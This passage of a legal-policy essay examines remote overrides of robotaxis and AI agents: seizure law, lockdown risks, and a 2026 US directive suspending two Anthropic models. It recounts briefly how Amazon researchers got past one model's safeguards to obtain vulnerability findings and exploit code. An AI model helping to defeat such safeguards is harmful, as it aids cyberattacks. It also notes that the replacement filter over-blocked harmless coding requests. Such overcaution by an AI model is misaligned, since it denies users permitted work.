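| Produces an output for a person to act on, or only reacts to a momentary condition | 467 | 71 |
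| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Acts over several steps with little supervision | 5 | 30 |

The 30 cases of missing technology in the last row include 15 vehicles and 8 robots, but only 6 software agents, so they provide little evidence about agents like the resident's shopping agent.

In some cases, the missing technology also wasn't an override. One of Perez's examples is a 2016 crash that killed the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot. The car drove under a white truck because its cameras couldn't distinguish the truck from a bright sky. A system that detected the truck might have saved him, but an official who could stop the car remotely would hardly have had time to do so. Like NHTSA's letter, this case supports better sensing at least as much as better overrides.

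The 80% figure probably overstates how often stops fail, because a system stopped before it does harm is less likely to appear in an incident database. The coding is also uncertain. The two models' coding matched in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez re-examined 24 cases where their coding matched, chosen mainly because they were difficult or serious, and changed the coding of five.

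Perez found that authority was missing more often than technology, but this result depends partly on how he classified deepfakes and similar content. He counted these cases as missing authority, although he accepted in his coding scheme that no technology can reliably screen out such content in advance. A reader who gave that problem more weight would count many of them as missing technology. The classification affects the result less for agents, since few of them produced that kind of harm.

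Stops were more common for agents. Something stopped 32% of the systems that acted with little supervision, compared with 18% of those that only produced an output or reacted to a momentary condition. Perez can't tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. He also warns that the models' judgments about autonomy were among the least reliable in the study.

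In the remaining 340 incidents without a stop, somebody had a way to stthe system and didn't use it. The exact number is doubtful because it was hard to tell whether a stop had gone unused or had never been built. These cases resemble the escalator in Massachusetts, where riders walked past the button. Training and drills would probably do more to prevent them than new legal powers or another switch.

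## What the law requires before an official stops a vehicle or an agent

An official who is technically able to stop a vehicle or an agent may still have no legal right to do so. In the United States, the main constitutional limit is the Fourth Amendment, which bars the government from unreasonably searching or seizing people and their property. A court asks whether the official seized a person or property and, if so, whether the official had a good enough reason. A statute such as California's section 38751 can authorize officials to direct cars, but it can't lower the constitutional standard.

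### When a remote command becomes a seizure

In October 1984, a man fled police in a stolen car for about 20 miles and died when he hit a roadblock. His heirs alleged that police had parked an 18-wheel truck across both lanes behind a curve and pointed headlights at him as he approached. In *Brower v. Inyo County* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that stopping him this way would be a seizure, because police had ended his freedom of movement "through means intentionally applied". The Court left the lower courts to decide whether the seizure was reasonable.

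A remote stop command fits this test well because the officer sends it to halt the car and it does so. The Court added in *Brower* that officials can seize a person they never meant to stop, so an officer who mistypes a number and halts the wrong robotaxi has still seized the passenger. A stop caused by a software fault is more like the Court's example of a parked police car that slips its brake and pins a passerby, who might sue for negligence but would have no Fourth Amendment claim.

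In *Brendlin v. California* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a passenger could also challenge a traffic stop. Officers had pulled a car over to check its registration without any reason to think something was wrong. They recognised the passenger as a parole violator, searched him and the car, and found drug equipment. The Court reasoned that "any reasonable passenger" would have understood that the police were in control, as quoted in the ACLU of Northern California's *Supreme Court*. Before the ruling, The Volokh Conspiracy's *When A Police Officer Makes a Traffic Stop, Are Passengers "Seized"?* had compared the passenger to the contents of a seized package.

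The ruling doesn't settle the question for robotaxis. A FindLaw column pointed out that the Court left open whether police seize a taxi passenger when they pull over the cab. A taxi passenger might reasonably think the officer wants only the driver. A robotaxi has no driver, so a passenger who sees an officer approaching has more reason to feel detained.

A remote command that fails to stop a car is probably not a seizure. In *Torres v. Madrid* (2021), police shot a woman twice as she drove away, but she escaped. The U.S. Supreme Court held, five to three, that the officers seized her the instant the bullets struck, because they had used physical force on her body with intent to restrain her. Without such force, a seizure requires officers to gain control of the person. An electronic signal to the brakes doesn't touch anyone, so the car would have to respond before a seizure took place. The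 justices declined to discuss newer tools such as pepper spray and lasers, and they have not ruled on remote commands to cars.

Milder commands are harder to classify. The IACP Cyber Center's *Rules of the Road, Car Commandeering in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* describes scenarios from RAND in which an officer slows a car or moves cars out of the left lane to let a police vehicle pass. The people inside can still go where they want, so a court probably wouldn't call this a seizure. Sending the car to a police station against a passenger's will would be a seizure, even if the car never stopped on the way.

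It is also uncertain whether the Fourth Amendment applies when a company stops the car, because the amendment limits private companies only when they act on the government's behalf. A robotaxi company that holds a passenger on police orders is probably acting for the government. But if the law left the decision to the company, and the company took an officer's call as information rather than an order and chose to stop the car, the passenger might have no constitutional claim against anyone.

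### Stopping one suspect's car

For a brief stop, police need reasonable suspicion, which means specific facts that suggest a crime. They may also stop a car for any traffic violation they see, even if they really want to investigate something else.

Pearl, in *The Fourth Amendment in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, expects most stops of this second kind to disappear, because driverless cars will follow traffic law almost perfectly. So far they haven't. The Cruise car that drove away from a San Francisco officer in 2022 had attracted attention because its headlights were off, according to UC Davis School of Law's *TechCrunch Quotes Professor Joh on Police Stops of Autonomous Vehicles*. Since the company is responsible for the headlights, a fault in them is a poor reason to question a passenger.

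Police can also form suspicion from what they see of the passengers or from a reliable tip. A car without passengers gives them fewer grounds for suspicion. An odd route may only be a result of the car's software, and Pearl notes that a heavy load could as easily be a professor's books as drugs. But if an informant predicts that a man will put a brown suitcase into a driverless car and send it to a motel, and an officer watches him do it, the officer may stop the car. Police could also stop the car with a backpack bomb that worried the Mountain View police lieutenant, if somebody had seen the backpack go in.

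Legislators could try to avoid the requirement by making owners consent to stops in advance, as drivers in many states agree to breath tests. Pearl doubts that courts would accept consent to every kind of search but thinks a narrower law, limited to brief stops or a dog sniffing the outside of the car, would have a better chance.

A reliable remote stop could also lead to police needing a warrant to search a car. Since 1925, officers with probable cause (a stronger basis than reasonable suspicion) have been able to search a car without one, largely because the driver might leave before they could get it. Pearl suggests that this exception makes little sense for a car that must pull over for police and that its passengers can't drive away. Officers can now also apply for warrants electronically from the roadside. But the Supreme Court held in Michigan v. Thomas (1982) that police could still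 use the exception after they had immobilised a car, so the Court would have to depart from that ruling to require a warrant.

### Clearing a fire scene

The fire captain doesn't need to suspect anybody. A geofence order probably isn't a seizure, because it resembles a road closure and a passenger whose robotaxi turns around at the corner can still go almost anywhere else. Moving an occupied car away from the hydrant interferes more with the passenger, but moving it is easy to justify while the building is burning, especially if the passenger can get out.

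The justification lasts only as long as the emergency. In Michigan v. Tyler (1978), the Supreme Court held that firefighters may enter a burning building without a warrant and stay for a reasonable time to find the cause. Investigators who return later to look for evidence of arson generally need a warrant. By the same logic, the captain could keep robotaxis off the street while crews work but couldn't extend the order for two days to help detectives. A citywide travel ban would need a much stronger justification than one burning building.

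The fire also doesn't justify holding a particular passenger. If a police officer thinks someone in a robotaxi started it, the officer needs facts that point to that person, beyond their being in a car near the fire.

### Halting a fleet to find one passenger

Suppose an armed robber escapes in a robotaxi. Police don't know which one, so they ask the company to halt all its cars in San Francisco. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the area affected by the 2025 blackout, so police could detain hundreds of people they have no reason to suspect.

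The closest precedents concern checkpoints, where police stop cars without suspecting any individual driver. The Supreme Court allowed an immigration checkpoint 66 miles from the Mexican border in 1976 and a sobriety checkpoint in 1990. In both cases it found that the public interest outweighed a delay of a few seconds.

In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court considered six roadblocks that Indianapolis had set up to look for drugs. Police stopped 1,161 vehicles and arrested 104 motorists, or about one arrest for every eleven stops. That is a high rate for stops made without suspicion, but the Court still struck down the programme because its main purpose was ordinary crime control.

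The majority left room for emergencies, writing that police could almost certainly use "an appropriately tailored roadblock" to prevent an imminent terrorist attack or catch a dangerous criminal who was likely to flee along a particular route (Media Awareness Project, *Excerpts From Court's Opinion On Roadblocks For Drug Searches*). An armed robber might well qualify, but stopping every robotaxi in a city would be too broad. Police would have a better case for stopping only the cars that had picked up passengers within a few blocks of the robbery in the ten minutes after it.

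Treating every car equally may not be enough to justify a fleet halt, because the majority in *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* cared more about the purpose of the stops than about how evenly police made them. Thomas (2000) dissented because he understood the earlier cases to permit roadblocks that follow a plan limiting officers' discretion, though he doubted that those cases were right. A fleet halt would fit his reading of them, since a command to every car leaves officers no discretion about whom to stop.

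Police may not need to stop anyone to find the right car, because the company has a record of every trip. Orin Kerr, a law professor, discussed on The Volokh Conspiracy how investigators could reconstruct journeys from such records, perhaps with a warrant. In 2018 the Supreme Court required a warrant for a person's mobile phone location history but didn't decide what police need to obtain other companies' records. In an emergency, police could probably get the robber's location without a warrant. Halting the fleet is much harder to call reasonable when police can run a quick, narrow search instead.

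Some scholars want the law to limit the total number of stops as well as judge each one. *Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) proposes capping how many searches and seizures police may carry out in a given period. A halt affecting 500 passengers would use up 500 seizures, so police would have a reason to ask to stop fewer cars. Gregory Brazeal's work on mass seizure, whose abstract appears in the American Judges Association's *Should I Sign That Search Warrant?* (2020), discusses the 1960s, when courts had to respond to the growing use of stop-and-frisk. One command to a fleet could detain more people in a second than a stop-and-frisk patrol could in a week.

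### Joh's argument about automated seizures

In *Automated Seizures*, Elizabeth Joh argues that the law needs to prepare for stops in which nobody drives the suspect's car and no officer chases it. Traffic stops are the most common way American adults come into contact with police, so changing how they work would affect many people. Joh notes that people were already discussing automated stops as a desirable police tool, while scholars had paid little attention to how automated cars would change policing.

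Pearl reports Joh's prediction that automated cars could make enforcement more unequal at first, because people with higher incomes would buy them first and the police would go on stopping everyone else. Robotaxis have weakened that prediction a little, since a passenger needs only the fare. Stopping a car also takes an officer time and involves some risk, which limits how many stops a police force can make today. If an officer could stop a car with one tap on a screen, the legal standard would have to be the main limit, and reasonable suspicion is not a demanding standard.

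*Autonomous Vehicles and Police De-Escalation* (Woods, 2019) suggests that the power to shut off an automated car could prevent drivers from fleeing or running officers over, as long as it didn't violate the Fourth Amendment. In 2017, 47 American police officers died in accidents on duty, including 35 in vehicle crashes and six struck by vehicles while on foot. Fewer traffic violations would also mean fewer stops that could turn violent, which would particularly benefit the minority drivers whom police stop most often.

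However, much of this benefit doesn't depend on a remote stop. Woods also points out that if automated cars keep to the speed limit, officers can follow one until it stops or track its location instead. Joh's concern is therefore stronger for everyday policing, while a remote stop is easier to justify when waiting would put someone in danger.

### Whether a company must help

Section 38751 requires robotaxi companies to be able to respond to officials. Where no such statute applies, police may need a court order, and courts have limited what police can demand.

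The best-known case about a connected car is Company v. United States, which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 2003. The FBI wanted to listen to conversations in a car through an in-car assistance service, whose feature for recovering stolen vehicles let the operator open a phone connection to the car. While the FBI was listening, the people in the car couldn't use the service normally, even to summon help. Two of the three judges agreed that federal wiretap law could require the company to assist, but only with a minimum of interference with its service. They found the order unlawful because the eavesdropping effectively disabled the service.

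That limit comes from the wiretap statute, so it doesn't directly protect a company that police ask to stop a car. The case is still a useful warning, because a stop command that also cut off a passenger's emergency call button would create the danger that troubled the judges.

To stop a vehicle or an agent, federal investigators would more likely use the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders they need to exercise their authority. In United States v. New York Telephone Co. (1977), the Supreme Court used it to make a phone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court reasoned that the company was closely connected to the matter, the FBI needed its help, and the burden was small.

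An order to pull over one identified robotaxi would probably pass this test, since the company's staff already know how to do it. But nobody can steer Aurora's trucks remotely, and an order to build that ability would resemble the one a magistrate judge gave Apple in February 2016 to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Another magistrate judge, in Brooklyn, refused to issue a similar order that month. Apple objected to the first order, and the FBI got into the phone another way before any higher court ruled. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act can force a company to create a new capability, and no appeals court appears to have applied it to stopping a customer's car.

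Even a clear answer would be of little use to the fire captain, because the Act supports a court's existing authority, such as a warrant it has issued, and getting an order takes time. A statute that requires the capability in advance suits emergencies much better.

### Britain and Germany

British police have a broader power to stop vehicles than American police. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a constable in uniform can require anyone driving on a road to stop, even without suspecting an offence. In the United States, Delaware v. Prouse (1979) generally bars officers from stopping a single car at random to check the driver's licence. Because the British power relies on a driver to obey it, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adapts police powers to stop and seize vehicles so that they cover cars that drive themselves. The Act also provides for licensed operators, who are responsible for detecting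 and dealing with problems on journeys where nobody in the car is in charge.

This gives British police authority over the car but no means of controlling it themselves. Unless the car recognises the officer's signal, someone at the operator has to act. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires a driverless car to have a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate the automated driving function at any time and approve manoeuvres that the car proposes when it gets stuck. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car constantly. If the supervisor deactivates the function, the car must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. The supervisor must then contact any passengers and take the necessary safety measures.

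German road users must follow police signals, and officers may stop them for traffic checks without suspecting an offence. A supervisor who receives a police request can therefore stop the car, but the car must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and refuse one that would endanger people, including the passenger. A statute requires this safeguard, so it doesn't depend only on the company's engineers.

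The European Convention on Human Rights also binds both countries. In Gillan and Quinton v. the United Kingdom (2010), the European Court of Human Rights found that a British power to stop and search people without suspicion had too few safeguards against arbitrary use. A power to halt any car remotely, with no limits on when police could use it, would be open to the same objection.

### What suspending an agent is in law

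When a company suspends an AI agent on its own initiative, it is usually exercising a right under its contract with the user. The Fourth Amendment doesn't apply. A user whose shopping agent stops after paying for groceries can complain to the company or sue for breach of contract, but the terms of service will probably favour the company.

If a government orders the suspension, the law of car stops is a poor guide, because an agent has no occupants to seize. The resident would have to argue that officials had seized property, which the Supreme Court defined in United States v. Jacobsen (1984) as meaningfully interfering with someone's possession of it. The resident owns the money in their bank account and may own files that the agent has created, so blocking access to either could count as a seizure. It is less clear that the resident possesses the agent itself, because it runs on a company's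 servers and the resident only has permission to use it.

Kerr argues that copying data seizes it when no human observes the data and the copying interrupts "the stream of possession or transmission", according to the article abstract that the privacy blogger Dissent (2010) reproduced in *Kerr*. An order that freezes an agent halfway through sending a payment is partly analogous, because it also interrupts a transmission, though nobody copies anything. No court appears to have decided whether suspending an AI agent is a seizure.

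Several kinds of order might reach an agent:

- A search warrant can make a company hand over an account's records, but this doesn't in itself stop the agent.
- An injunction can stop software directly. In 2011 a federal court in Connecticut let the government take over the servers that controlled Coreflood, a program that criminals had installed on other people's computers, and send those computers a command to stop running it.
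- A warrant can sometimes authorise changes on private machines. In 2021 the FBI used one to delete tools that hackers had left on hundreds of email servers, in many cases before the owners knew.
- An order under the All Writs Act might require the company that hosts an agent to suspend it in support of a warrant.

The Coreflood and email cases give some support to officials who want to stop an agent running on a user's own computer. But the owners of those machines had never wanted the criminals' software, whereas the resident chose the shopping agent and may want it to keep running. A judge would therefore have more reason to hear the resident's side.

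The Constitution normally requires the government to give people notice and a hearing before it takes their property. In an emergency, the hearing can come afterwards. A user may still struggle to get one, because officials will often send the order to the company, which may be the only party with a clear right to contest it. H.R. 9917, for example, provides for petitions from the company. A person can ask a federal court to return property seized under a warrant, but that remedy is better suited to recovering files than to restarting a session.

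European users may have more protection. The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to give reasons when they suspend an account for illegal content or a breach of their terms. Online platforms must also offer a way to complain. It is unclear whether a shopping agent is a hosting service under that law. Even if it is, the resident won't learn from a statement of reasons whether the groceries are still coming.

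## Can emergency powers be kept to emergencies?

A later hearing can correct one bad order, but it doesn't limit how many orders officials give. Critics worry that an override power created for fires and terrorist attacks will end up in everyday use. They argue that overrides make it easy to restrict what people do, and that officials use a power more often and more widely when it is easy to use. They add that the people affected can't resist when the car has no steering wheel or the model runs on someone else's server.

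Goodall makes this argument about cars in his study of lockdowns. His main example is the 2013 Boston manhunt, when every car still had a human driver.

### The Boston lockdown

On April 15, 2013, two bombs at the Boston Marathon killed three spectators and injured hundreds. Days later the two suspects killed an officer in Cambridge and shot at police in Watertown, and one escaped. By 2 a.m. on April 19, residents were getting automated phone calls and notes on their doors advising them to stay inside. Shortly after 8 a.m. the governor, Deval Patrick, asked everyone in the Boston area to do so. Police cordoned off 20 blocks of Watertown and searched them building by building. Public transport stopped, taxis left the streets for part of the day, and nearly all businesses, offices and universities closed.

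The lockdown lasted 16 hours, and the search did not find the suspect. Patrick lifted his request shortly after 6 p.m. A Watertown resident who lived outside the cordon then found the suspect lying injured in a boat in the back yard. Police had him in custody by 9 p.m. They had hunted the Oklahoma City bomber in 1995 and the Washington-area snipers in 2002 without a lockdown.

Staying indoors was voluntary, although Patrick announced that businesses "will remain closed until further notice". In a survey of 500 Massachusetts residents, 91% approved of what the government had done. In a national Washington Post poll, however, 48% worried that the government would go too far in its investigation, while 41% worried that it wouldn't go far enough.

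Estimates of the economic loss ranged from about $250 million to $330 million for the day, though Goodall notes that businesses later recovered much of this. He also estimates how many police a forced lockdown would need. Boston had about one officer on duty for every 634 residents, while the usual ratio for crowd control is one for every 100 people, so the city would need roughly six times as many officers. People at home need less policing than a crowd, so the true figure may be lower, but no city could enforce a lockdown for long without its residents' cooperation.

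### What automated cars would make cheaper

Goodall describes several ways to lock down a city of automated cars with very few officers. Officials could close roads on the digital maps the cars use to navigate. Transport agencies already send road closures to map services automatically, so the map companies might not need to agree. A company that supplies the more detailed maps used for automated driving could insert a "digital fence", which a car won't cross even if its sensors detect an empty road.

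Because the cars obey traffic rules so strictly, police might also be able to close a street to them with a single cone or a strip of police tape, without posting an officer. Protesters have already immobilised a robotaxi by putting a cone on its hood. Jamming the cars' radio signals is another possibility, but US law forbids state and local authorities to do it. Federal agencies can seek a waiver, and they reportedly used jammers at the 2009 presidential inauguration to guard against remote-controlled bombs.

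A person who can take the wheel can defeat all of these methods. In a car without a steering wheel, the passenger would need a remote driver, and there would be far too few remote drivers for a whole city.

The first claim is right about enforcement, but enforcement is only part of the cost. Most of Boston's loss was lost business, and a shop without customers loses the same amount whether its street is closed by police or on a map. Officials would still hear from angry shopkeepers, but they wouldn't have to pay for thousands of hours of police overtime. A closure on a map also stops only cars, so people in central Boston could still walk, while people in a distant suburb might be stuck.

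The second claim, that lockdowns would be more frequent, longer and wider if they were easier to impose, is Goodall's prediction, and he offers no data for it. The evidence from devices already in cars is mixed. Lenders' use of starter locks over missed payments fits his prediction well. OnStar can also slow a stolen car remotely with little effort, but this has been rare, and police must first confirm the theft and have the car in sight. Officials may well use a power sparingly, even if it is easy to use, when each use must meet strict conditions.

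The third claim is strong for cars without manual controls. A driver with a sick child in 2013 could plead with the officer at a roadblock. A passenger whose car refuses to enter a closed street can plead only with the company, which may not answer the phone or may not have permission to make an exception.

The law may not offer much help either. The US Constitution generally protects travel between states, but courts disagree about whether it protects travel within a state, and the Supreme Court has declined to settle the question. Several state constitutions protect travel within the state. Courts have upheld local curfews during riots and civil disorder, provided that people got reasonable notice. In Massachusetts, mayors and city managers must give two hours' notice of a curfew. A similar rule for digital fences would make them much slower to take effect, but it would give people time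 to get home.

### Goodall's proposed limits

Goodall's first limit is that officials should use the least restrictive means that will work. They should close the smallest area for the shortest time, stop as few kinds of transport as possible and let essential trips continue. They should ask for cooperation before compelling it. He wants exceptions for medical emergencies, essential workers, people caring for relatives and people with special needs. He also wants officials to set clear criteria for starting and ending a lockdown, review it regularly and let it expire unless somebody explicitly renews it.

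Herman Leonard, a Harvard professor, thinks politicians should make emergency decisions that affect a whole city. He told Congress that commanders in the Boston manhunt had been right to treat the request to stay indoors as a policy question and pass it to elected leaders. A police officer can decide to stop one car, but is poorly placed to weigh the needs of a manhunt against closing clinics and schools for a day.

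These are principles rather than a draft law, and Goodall doesn't propose a maximum number of hours or name a body to carry out the review. They are still a useful test for any override power, including one over software.

### The directive of June 12, 2026

In June 2026, the US government cut off access to two AI models worldwide by sending their developer a single letter, which took almost no money or effort. No American government has yet used car software to lock down a city.

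Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for cyberdefence. On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. the next day, and users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

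The government didn't publish the letter, so early accounts relied on Anthropic's description. Bloomberg published a copy on June 16, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. Anthropic's summary was accurate on the main point. According to Bloomberg's report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" the company needed a licence to export either model anywhere or release it to any "foreign person", and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, except permanent residents, and included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

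American citizens could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic cut them off too. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that it did this because the order took effect immediately and it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". We have only the company's word for this, but it is plausible, since chatbot users rarely have to prove their nationality and each mistake could have led to a penalty.

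### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He gave no facts to support this. White House adviser David Sacks wrote on social media that a trusted partner had found the weakness, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter.

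Anthropic and the government gave different accounts of the talks and the danger. Someone at the company told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, without describing the threat. An official told Axios that the two sides had already been talking for hours by then. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, Anthropic wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness.

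Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested these findings and reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is correct, withdrawing Fable took away very little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety group FAR.AI, made a similar point in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), saying "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market".

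These tests come from the company with the most to gain from them, though there is some outside support. Katie Moussouris, head of the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her and thought the government's reaction was "way out of line" with its contents.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. Asked who had done the analysis, he named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says the same center has tested both its old and new safeguards and considers them extraordinarily strong. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because strong safeguards can still have one dangerous gap. But the public can't judge whether there was an emergency without seeing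 what the center found before June 12.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it now needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to China, but it had never used one this broadly.

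Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One permits interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other covers an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities give some factual basis for that fear, but the second provision is an odd reason to cut off civilians in countries such as Canada.

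It is harder to say whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it when the user sends a prompt and gets an answer while the model stays on the company's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the export-control bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein reasons that it did so because the controls had not traditionally covered such access.

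The Commerce Department's best argument may rest on distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained of foreign laboratories doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make object code a controlled release, distillation probably doesn't make a chatbot's answers one.

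Rozenshtein offers the department a narrower theory, under which an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed for, say, a cyberattack tool. That theory would support blocking those answers better than it would support blocking two whole models. The directive looks legally weak at its full breadth, but no court has ruled on it.

### How the restriction ended

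On June 26 Lutnick allowed selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos again. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding.

Anthropic also made broader promises to give the government early access to new models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued existing work. The controls lasted 18 days, but these commitments have no stated end. An emergency power can have lasting effects even when the government gives it up promptly, because a company will agree to a lot to get its product back.

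Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome of the standoff a "fragile truce". Anthropic had particular reason to settle, because only weeks earlier it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing at a valuation above $900 billion. It was capable of resisting the government, and was already fighting the Pentagon in court, but a lawsuit would have been a slow way to get two models back.

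One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did sue. The legal-technology company, which has employees in Canada, asked a federal court on June 23 to cancel the directive, The Next Web (2026) reported. Companies normally challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress exempted export controls from that act's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review, as Civic Source's *50 U.S.C. § 4821* shows. Legion could still argue that the department had exceeded its powers, but it dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The next company to receive such a letter will therefore face the same uncertainty.

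There are signs that the power spread to a second company without a second letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had asked OpenAI to limit the release. OpenAI might have agreed without the threat of controls, since it called this a short-term step and an executive order of June 2 had already encouraged companies to share models with the government voluntarily. But Kessler told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route. This is better evidence for the second claim than anything yet available about cars.

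### Boston and the directive compared

The trigger in Boston was an armed fugitive who had already killed people, as everyone in the city knew. The directive followed a report of a weakness that, on the public evidence, had not yet hurt anybody. A government doesn't have to wait for casualties, but the less visible a danger is, the more the public needs an explanation. Patrick gave his reasons to the whole city, while Lutnick wrote privately to one company and named a risk without giving the evidence for it.

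Boston's restrictions covered one metropolitan area for 16 hours. The directive applied worldwide for 18 days to models that, by Anthropic's count, had reached hundreds of millions of people. The directive wasn't necessarily harsher, because losing access to a chatbot for a day is much less serious than being unable to leave home. Patrick and Lutnick both used the phrase "until further notice", so the people affected had no end date to plan around.

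Review was weak in June. Kessler said that an "is informed" letter did not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a list of questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, what would persuade him to lift the restriction and who would decide. A company whose product is restricted needs the last two answers on the first day so that it can work towards getting the product back.

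### The cost of not acting

Supporters of emergency powers reply that people can also die when officials hesitate. If the fugitive in Boston had been carrying another bomb, closing shops for a day would have been well worth it to keep crowds off the streets. The blogger thezvi doubted the government's case in June, but still warned in *The Once And Future Fable #2* against assuming that the company would be right next time. A developer may one day insist that a model is safe and be badly wrong.

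This is a good argument for having some power to stop a model, but shutting one down can also put people at risk. Alistair Carns, a British MP, said hospitals in Britain had been using Fable. Allied governments had been relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Whoever orders a shutdown needs to consider the attacks that those defenders will miss without the model.

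Supporters also argue that a written power can be narrower than an improvised one. Representative Ted Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models, as quoted in his office's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*. His bill, H.R. 9917, lets the Secretary of Homeland Security act only after an incident, so it probably wouldn't have allowed the June directive.

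However, H.R. 9917 would amend the Homeland Security Act and leave export-control law unchanged, so a government that couldn't meet the bill's conditions could still use that law to send another letter. If Congress wants the bill's new power to replace this improvised one, the bill has to say so.

### Section 38751 and H.R. 9917 against the proposed limits

Goodall wrote his limits for lockdowns, but they also suit geofence orders and AI shutdowns. The table applies them to California's section 38751 (as reproduced by FindLaw) and H.R. 9917 (as set out in U.S. Congress documents).

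| Proposed limit | Section 38751 | H.R. 9917 |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive means | Duration must reflect a reasonable assessment, but the area has no maximum size | Action must be proportionate to the incident |
| Automatic end | Yes, but officials can extend an order repeatedly | None |
| Exceptions for essential needs | None | None |
| Political decision for wide restrictions | Any emergency official can decide | A cabinet secretary decides |
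| Review | None specified | Petition to the Secretary, review by the D.C. Circuit and a report to Congress |

An April 2025 draft of California's rules had a weaker time limit. It would have kept driverless vehicles out of an area until the agency that sent the message allowed them back (California DMV, 2025). A busy fire department that forgot to do so could have left a street closed to them for days. Under the definition that the California DMV adopted in 2026, the closure lasts only as long as the official specifies, so it expires even if the official forgets about it.

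The missing limit on area is more worrying. Suppose a bomber escapes in San Francisco and a dispatcher sends every robotaxi company a message covering the whole city for 12 hours. The manhunt is an emergency under section 38751, and a city's name is arguably a customary way of identifying a location. The companies would have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave. Nobody above the dispatcher would have to approve the order, and there would be no exception for a resident who relied on robotaxis to get to dialysis. Human drivers could still use the roads, so this would fall well short of the Boston lockdown, but it would become more like a lockdown as more people gave up driving. Requiring a mayor's approval for any order covering more than a neighbourhood would prevent this without delaying a fire captain's smaller orders.

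H.R. 9917 does better on who decides and on review. The Secretary's report to Congress must cover the finding that led to the order, the actions ordered and the company involved. But the bill sets no deadline for the report and doesn't require the Secretary to publish it. A more serious problem is that the orders have no end date. If they expired after, say, seven days unless the Secretary renewed them, a company wouldn't have to bargain for their removal.

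## Who keeps the keys and how orders are verified

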